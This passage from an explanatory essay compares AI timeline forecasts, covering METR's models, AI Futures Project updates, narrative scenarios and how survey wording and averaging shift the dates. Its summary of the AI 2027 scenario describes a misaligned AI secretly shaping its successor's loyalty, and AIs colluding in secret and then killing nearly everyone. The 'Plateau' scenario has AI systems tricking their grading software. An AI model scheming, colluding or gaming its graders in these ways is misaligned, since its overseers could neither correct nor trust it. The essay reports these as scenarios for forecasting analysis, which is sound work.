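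The modellers kept superexponential growth, although users of the model's website can turn it off. With Kokotajlo's inputs, turning it off delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent years, the date moves up to 2030. METR found that changing this one input, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. titotal's objection to the curve therefore also applies to the rebuilt model.

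### A simpler model without time horizons

METR's alternative, published in February 2026, has 8 inputs instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. It follows the share of AI research and development that AI can do, using two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first equation, S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as many people when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as many when AI does 99%. The exponent α determines how much extra labor helps, the exponent ζ determines how much extra computing power helps, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find.

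In the second equation, the automated share rises along an S-shaped curve (σ) as effective compute, C × S, increases. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how steeply the share rises.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, even under deliberately cautious assumptions. The model assumes that AI never does all the work and that growth can be superexponential only if the inputs also grow superexponentially. The date depends most on how fast improvements become harder to find and how slowly capability turns into automation. A date after 2036 requires pessimistic values for both.

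This makes a date in the early 2030s look less dependent on time horizons than titotal's critique might suggest. But the two models have the same basic structure, and METR's inputs are educated guesses taken partly from other timelines models, so the models' agreement is weak evidence. The simpler model is also hard to test against the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### Anchoring on coding speed and revenue

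By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the requirement and gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

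An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the modellers extrapolate the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

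The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average answer was a factor of 4. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

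Keeping Kokotajlo's other two inputs, the date depends on the present uplift as follows:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings of the gain needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Estimates of how much AI helps today vary widely, yet the dates in the table are only 20 months apart. The doubling time matters at least as much, and the evidence for it is weaker. Answers to Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain doubled about every two months. The modellers raised this to about 3.5 months because the model behind the later answers was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who expected slower growth. If employees overestimated the uplift by a constant factor, the trend would not change much, but growing enthusiasm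 would make the gain appear to double faster than it did.

The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The modellers extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project concedes that revenue also depends on things like profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

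All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors tried to avoid looking at the results while making their estimates, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his inputs for that method. All three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so a mistake there would affect them all.

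### How the dates moved

The dates below are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own medians for the Automated Coder, after they adjusted the model's results.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | The rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |

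In April, the main evidence was METR's revised time horizon measurements and results for new models such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention that Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly and that some AI company researchers they respect expected automated research even sooner.

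The forecasters had never agreed whether to allow for government action that slows AI down, so the August update specified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects regulation to cause long delays could therefore accept the model completely and still predict a later date.

The medians hide a much larger disagreement about how late the Automated Coder might be. These are the August forecasts of all three authors:

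| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and use the same model, but Lifland's 90% date is 40 years later than Kokotajlo's. They use different inputs and adjust the model's results differently. Kokotajlo barely changed his result, while Lifland moved his dates later because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and AI companies may run short of training data. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he thought was overconfident and reduced to 60%.

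### The November 2026 forecasts

In November the group changed its forecasts again, mainly because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress far more than the model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which in their model must also be able to do everything an Automated Coder does. With the change, Lifland's forecast for full coding automation had moved from 2030 to 2027 in under three months.

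They used several methods, most of them much simpler than the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the new estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
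| Trend in how much faster staff say they work | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. The group threw out every simulation in which AI was not yet speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance, so only a small and unusual set of simulations remained. The straight-line projection of research taste is more informative because it does not require AI to speed up research any further. It still gives 2027 because the recent pace is already well above the historical one. But most of the methods depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own reports, or both, so they could all be wrong together.

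The same METR report also influenced the people who built the older models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI is speeding up AI research much more than he had realised, and that full automation of that research is nearer than he had thought. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In 2020, her median forecast for transformative AI was three decades away.

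Others accept much of the evidence about AI research but not the forecasts for other fields. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that matches top experts in every field as one more research milestone. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute this step. They think AI companies will need data from medicine, law, management and other work outside AI research, which will take time to collect however good the AI researchers are. METR studied only AI research, so its report cannot show whether they are right.

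A similar difficulty could delay expert-level AI by 20 months in a variant of the model from *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). The variant separates two skills that the original model combines. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at full scale, which AI can practise because the results are easy to check. The other is judging whether a better test score means that the AI is more useful, which is much harder to check. AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027 if both skills improve at the original model's rate, but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

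The slower rate is a guess, and a lower one would delay the date further. Even so, February 2029 is more than 20 years before the LEAP experts' median date for AGI, even though their definition is less demanding. To get a date near 2050 from this kind of model, a modeller would have to assume a much more severe bottleneck, or a sharp slowdown in computing power and algorithms before AI can do most of the research.

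## What do narrative scenarios claim, and how likely is any one of them?

A model can produce a date of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher without covering who would build it, who would try to steal it, or whether anyone would switch it off. Scenario writers work out possible answers to these questions and arrange them into a sequence of events. They do this for different reasons, and a reader needs to know why a scenario was written before relying on its dates.

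Only a predictive scenario is a forecast, because it describes what its authors expect to happen. A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors want to happen. A planning scenario describes something that could plausibly happen, so that a government or company can test its plans against it.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It says that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it is not recommending anything.

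OpenBrain, the fictional American company at the centre of the story, concentrates on AI that is good at AI research. Faster research would keep it ahead of its American rivals and of a Chinese company called DeepCent. Each of OpenBrain's systems helps to build the next one:

| Date in the story | System | Main ability | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5 times |
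| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, quickly and cheaply | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain learns as much in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

The step from Agent-2 to Agent-3 adds little speed. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Yet algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra coding labor brings diminishing returns and Agent-3 still lacks research taste, the skill of choosing the right experiments. Six months later, Agent-4 has that skill too and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It would go faster still with more computing power for experiments.

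Those six months matter most to the story, and the evidence for them is thin. The AI Futures Project describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI's effects on AI research start to compound. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027. The project calls this pace roughly its median guess, but thinks progress could be up to about five times faster or slower, so the events of that year could take about five years.

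In the scenario, economic effects come later than technical ones. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new jobs, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. Official statistics would show little sign of a transformation, even though the system that will cause it already exists.

#### The two endings

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent, which runs a copy of Agent-2 that Chinese intelligence stole in February, is only two months behind.

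In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials and gradually takes over decisions in business, government and the military. American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story alone can't establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The President transfers most of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which helps it keep up with China. A superintelligence that follows human orders arrives in April 2028, and the following years bring cures,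 great wealth and a world government under American control.

Even the slowdown lasts only a few months, so both endings assume very rapid progress. The outcome for humanity depends on whether two committee members change sides, which suggests that the authors claim to know little about events after October 2027.

#### How the authors chose the events

The authors drafted by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the race version without aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the slowdown version afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. According to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, this version was harder to write because they had to get from a difficult situation to a good result. The race ending is therefore better evidence of what the authors expected.

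Five background studies support the story, covering timelines, takeoff speed, computing power, security and the goals that AIs might develop. The timelines study contains the model that titotal criticised. The authors also ran tabletop exercises, a kind of war game where people play the leaders of companies and governments and react to each other's moves. These exercises can suggest how a president might respond to a theft, which trends in computing power cannot, but they rely on the players' beliefs about how a president would behave, which may be wrong.

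### *AI 2040*, a plan in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its next large scenario after *AI 2027*, in July 2026. The two look much alike, but the group presents *AI 2040* as what should happen and claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

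Axios' *First look* (2026) outlines the plan, in which the major powers would make an international deal and the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then improve their systems slowly and safely, taking perhaps a decade to make progress that might otherwise take a year. The extra time would help governments deal with job losses, concentrated power and the danger of losing control of AI.

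The closest thing to a forecast in *AI 2040* is 2030, the date without government action, so the 13-year gap between its title and that of *AI 2027* does not mean that the group moved its forecast back by that much. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the new scenario a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Kokotajlo also describes it as a proposal in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, and then discusses the likeliest alternatives, some of them disastrous.

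A plan can reasonably be improbable, but it must be possible. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that the plan takes too much for granted about politics. It seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that only a deal with China can slow. The reader thought it more likely that the government would take over the AI companies.

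### Planning scenarios and the slow futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures in which to test their policies:

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, very little economic gain, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wide adoption, considerable job losses, many harms not contained |
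| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom in which people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Large economic growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from misaligned AI |

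The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and set two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, and the experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that seemed most varied and informative. The 2026 update keeps this framework but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

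This procedure selects scenarios for variety, so it gives no information about their probability. The Government Office for Science declines to say how likely any of the five is. Having five scenarios is no reason to give each one a 20% chance, or to give slow progress a 40% chance because two of them feature it.

#### A plateau

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains a more detailed story of slow progress. The centre built five scenarios by varying whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control it, and gave each scenario two endings. It also used feedback from outside experts and spoke informally with people from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

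In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of high-quality data. They train their systems by trial and error, using software that grades each attempt. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but every other field needs its own grading software, and the AI systems often learn to trick it. Skills from one field don't carry over well to others. General-purpose agents get sidetracked on long tasks, while specialised ones become routine tools for accountants and programmers. By late 2026, progress has largely stalled and investors are losing interest.

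In one scenario, the leading company gambles in 2027 on one last training run, using five times as much computing power as any public model has. In one ending, the run produces only a modest improvement, AI shares crash, start-ups close, and by 2029 people regard AI as an ordinary tool that tens of millions use every day. In the other ending, the run succeeds. Another company soon publishes a similar model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks hits shops, logistics networks and local governments. Several years of slow progress therefore don't guarantee a calm outcome.

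The early part of this story has already proved wrong, because it has both progress and funding stalling by late 2026, and neither has stalled. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. "Slow Burn" is now the better slow scenario to use, because it was written with those results in mind.

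The mechanism in "Plateau" remains plausible, though, because most of AI's recent gains have been in fields where a computer can check the work. Such scenarios also show that a forecast written as a story doesn't have to have an early date. *AI 2027* has early dates because its authors believe that AI will speed up AI research.

### One belief, three dates

The gap between the most likely year in *AI 2027* and its authors' later medians may surprise anyone who hasn't worked through the arithmetic.

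Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's median estimate is that AGI will take another five years, and that her uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution. This is a bell curve drawn on a scale of ratios, so AGI is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice the median time. A number called sigma, here 0.9, sets the width of the curve. She then sees a 22% chance that AGI takes less than two and a half years and a 22% chance that it takes more than ten.

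The most likely delay (the mode) is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), and the average delay (the mean) is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). With a sigma of 0.9, those factors are about 0.44 and 1.5:

| How she summarises her belief | Delay | Date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.2 years | Mid-2027 |
| Median | 5 years | April 2030 |
| Mean | 7.5 years | October 2032 |

She could truthfully answer "2027", "2030" or "2032" without changing her forecast. The mean, 2032, is the latest of the three because a small chance of a very long delay raises it.

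The real authors differed in a similar way. Their medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication. The group kept the story in 2027 because that was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.

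Alexander suggests reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly. This is close to the 18% chance, in the invented example, that AGI arrives by the most likely date. A reader who takes the scenario as a claim that AGI will *probably* arrive by 2027 is assuming a chance above 50%, more than double Alexander's figure.

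The forecaster's median can also move later just because time passes. If AGI hasn't arrived by December 2026, she must rule out all earlier dates, which moves her median from April 2030 to about December 2030 even if she has learned nothing else. This effect alone may explain a shift of a few months.

#### Why a step-by-step story runs fast

The way the story was written also favours an early date. Its writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, and the most likely answer is rarely a surprise. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes the result as "unrealistically smooth". At least one disruption, such as strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation, is quite likely, but each is unlikely on its own, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step leaves them all out.

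Suppose 20 events could each seriously delay AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 36%. A story with none of these events is still more likely than a story with any particular one, even though at least one will probably happen. MIRI uses this reasoning to explain why the most likely story could end in late 2027 while the median story ends around 2030 or 2031. MIRI also predicts that people will look back and call the scenario too fast because an unlikely event happened.

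Unexpected breakthroughs could also make AI arrive sooner, but they can't move the date as much when the scenario already reaches superhuman research within two and a half years.

### How probability falls as a story gets longer

A scenario is a conjunction of claims, so it is fully correct only if all of them are. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Even if each step has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

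*AI 2027* contains far more than ten steps, so the chance that every detail comes true is practically zero. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Lifland says that the team chose what it considered most likely for the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, but had to fill in many details that it considered individually unlikely. For example, the team felt it had to specify the exact goals that the AI develops, even though nobody can predict them well.

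The 11% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how likely the main claim is, because many steps in a scenario could fail without changing the outcome. If China never stole Agent-2, OpenBrain could still build Agent-3, and if OpenBrain failed, a rival a few months behind might succeed. If the main claim needs only four of the ten steps, its probability is 41%, and other routes to the same result would raise it further.

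People can also easily underestimate the probability of later steps. The probability given to step nine should be conditional on the first eight having happened. Today it may seem doubtful that a government would take emergency powers over AI companies, but it would seem much less doubtful after AI had automated AI research and a foreign power had stolen the results.

Long stories of slow progress have the same problem. "Plateau" requires a shortage of data, grading software that AI can trick, a fall in investment and a disappointing final training run, and multiplying the probabilities of those events would also give a small number. This is a good reason to distrust any detailed story, but it isn't a reason to favour late dates over early ones.

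### Why detail makes a story convincing

Extra detail makes a story less likely to be true but often makes it feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented this in 1983, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. About 85% judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

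Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the sequence easier to believe.

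Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a broader account, called support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which gives it a certain amount of support, and its judged probability is its share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event to be more likely when its description is broken into parts, because they think of evidence that the general description didn't bring to mind. When Tversky and Koehler asked students what share of deaths had natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%.

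A scenario could have the same effect. In a made-up example, "AGI by 2030" starts with a support of 2 and "something else happens" has 8, so the judged probability is 20%. A vivid account of how AGI could arrive by 2030 might double the first number, raising the judged probability to 33% even if it contained no new evidence. *AI 2027* seems well suited to this, since Alexander rewrote the whole text in an engaging style. A story as detailed as "Plateau" could then increase the support for the alternative and bring the probability back down.

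Support theory also gives a reason to doubt the answers to short survey questions. If people overlook possibilities that nobody spells out, a one-line question about AGI might make them underestimate how many ways it could arrive. No amount of detail is neutral, so comparing several scenarios is safer than reading one or none.

These experiments were about bank tellers, diplomacy and causes of death, so they can't show how much *AI 2027* changed its readers' minds. Writing it also didn't simply make the authors believe their own story, since Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to a later date while they were working on it.

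### What a scenario reveals that a probability hides

The AI Futures Project calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It considers the attempt worthwhile for the same reason that the American military simulates wars over Taiwan. Describing the whole sequence of events made the authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their view of how likely something was. Concrete claims also let other people check later who was right.

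A scenario can be wrong in many details and still be right about the direction of events. The group's main example is a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He made many mistakes in it, but he anticipated AI systems that reason step by step, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. A planner who had prepared for those developments would have benefited.

Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible events with serious consequences without first agreeing on how likely they are. They recommend using AI forecasts the same way, to decide which scenarios to plan for. They also want forecasters to answer more conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Scenarios can supply such questions. *AI 2027*, for instance,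 suggests asking how likely a government is to halt an AI project when the evidence of danger is strong but incomplete and a rival is two months behind.

Writing a scenario would also test the panels' forecasts. A scenario based on the LEAP experts' dates would have to cover the 20 years between AI completing a full day's software task and reaching AGI. The writer would have to explain what holds AI back in 2035, when it has been doing a programmer's daily work for five years, and why nobody has found a way around the obstacle.

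## How much of the gap comes from wording and averaging?

Part of that 20-year wait may come from how the questions are worded, since a small change of wording can move a forecast by decades. The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues report that researchers in the 2023 survey who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 researchers forecast full automation of labor, which is about occupations, and their forecast as a group did not reach 50% until 2116.

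Chance decided which question each person received, according to AI Impacts, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI. The 69-year gap must therefore come almost entirely from the questions and whatever led up to them. The two earlier surveys had similar gaps:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
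| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Taken literally, the definitions imply that full automation would arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents predicted it would come later, but the two questions differed in more than their definitions.

Before giving a date for all jobs, people who received the occupations question forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Grace and colleagues sorted these last jobs into categories, and the most common was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Support theory predicts something similar, because having an obstacle in mind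 makes "not yet" seem more likely.

Another difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation could allow for wars and other disasters, but this can't explain much of the gap. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the survey for AI Impacts, full automation reaches a 20% probability in 2051, about when HLMI passes 50%. For the missing assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect a roughly 60% chance of a disaster that stops AI progress before mid-century.

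Some respondents may also have misread the question. They may have assumed that occupations include physical work while tasks are purely mental, or they may have forecast when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The second mistake is easy to make, since the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording excludes deployment.

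In a third set of answers from the same survey, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, since reaching human-level performance in one area of AI is easier than doing every task.

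Writers who quote a date from the survey nearly always choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both that and the later date for full automation, and 13 gave neither. If writers had usually quoted the full-automation date instead, *AI 2027* would have looked about 90 years ahead of expert opinion rather than about 20.

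### Naming a year or giving a probability

The survey also varied the answer format. Half the respondents named years and the other half gave probabilities, and each person used the same format throughout.

People who named years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two dates. Grace and colleagues weight the two question formats equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

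The typical answers, before any curve-fitting, show both effects at once:

| Median answer | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance at the longest interval offered | 50% within 40 years | 10% within 50 years |

In the HLMI column, people asked to name a year gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while people asked about the next 20 years gave only 30%. The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both formats, so the choice of format can't be its cause.

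The years listed in the question may have influenced people by suggesting that a wait of 40 or 50 years is reasonable. People who filled in the year themselves got no such hint. Whatever the reason, the effect appeared in all three surveys and for every kind of milestone.

These results make the survey's dates unreliable, but the changes between surveys are more reliable. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical and used both formats each time, so any bias from the wording should be much the same in 2022 and 2023. Even the 2023 format that produced the later forecast gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

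The format effect may also affect the comparison between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. LEAP's panelists gave years for AGI, while the AI Futures Project gave probabilities that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In the AI Impacts surveys, people gave earlier forecasts when asked for years than when asked for probabilities by fixed dates. If the effect is similar for these groups, putting both forecasts into the same format would widen the gap between them.

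### LEAP's "rapid progress" question

In its first round, in summer 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The average expert answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute initially announced these figures as the chance of each scenario.

Readers of the announcement noticed that the panelists had answered a different question. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote shares. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, but nobody could work out the 90% from the 55% alone.

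Two panelists could both answer 23% and still disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One might be sure that progress will be moderate and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The other might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise.

Vote shares also tend to overstate unlikely outcomes. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 10% × 80% + 90% × 15%, or 21.5%, more than double her own probability. The same arithmetic lowers a very confident expert's answer, so the published averages probably understate how far apart the panelists are.

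The institute corrected the paper and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute also clarified that the panelists were choosing the closest of three descriptions, so someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario would still have to pick that scenario.

The question asks about votes because the institute can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas nobody can objectively measure which of three long descriptions came true. As a result, the 23% figure is weak evidence of how likely the experts think rapid progress is, and it can't support a comparison with the bold predictions of AI company leaders.

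LEAP's later AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it doesn't have this flaw. It asks whether *more than half* of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which will either happen or not, so the 80% figure is a real probability.

### Removing a condition

LEAP's AGI date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does lowers the experts' 50% by 2050 to 40%, and their 75% by 2065 to 60%. The unconditional probability reaches 50% between those years, when the conditional probability is 62.5%. That is halfway from 50% to 75%, so a straight line between the two dates gives the middle of 2057. Removing the condition therefore moves the panel's date about seven years later and slightly widens its disagreement with the scenario writers.

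This calculation treats the panel as one person who gave both medians, and a real group can be very different. In this invented example, three panelists have the same medians as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, 80% for AGI before 2100 and 50% for AGI by 2050 if the condition holds:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 90% |
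| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 16%. If A had answered 50% in the second column, B 90% and C 20%, the two column medians would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 50%. To calculate that median correctly, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's own figures first, and until it does, 2057 is a rough guide.

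### Combining many opinions into one

Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, 10% and 2%. Their median is 10% and their mean is 24%, and either would be a fair summary of the group. If the first person raises their estimate to 90%, the mean rises to 34% and the median stays at 10%. For an event that most people think unlikely, a few confident believers can make the mean much higher than the median.

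A third method converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root (for three people). It gives 13% here and is far more sensitive to extreme doubt. If the most sceptical person says 0.02% instead of 2%, the mean hardly moves, but this method's answer falls from 13% to 3%. Such a large drop makes sense only if she has good reason to be so sure. Adamczewski considered the method for the AI Impacts data and found it unworkable, because many respondents were effectively certain one way or the other, and a single 0% makes the whole group's answer zero.

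Averaging years is worse. When researchers named the year by which full automation of labor would be 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years away, but a few enormous answers pulled the mean to about 784,000 years.

AI Impacts avoids this by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski tried the median instead, and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations because he regards them as two versions of one question. He gave the two equal weight:

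| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, using medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

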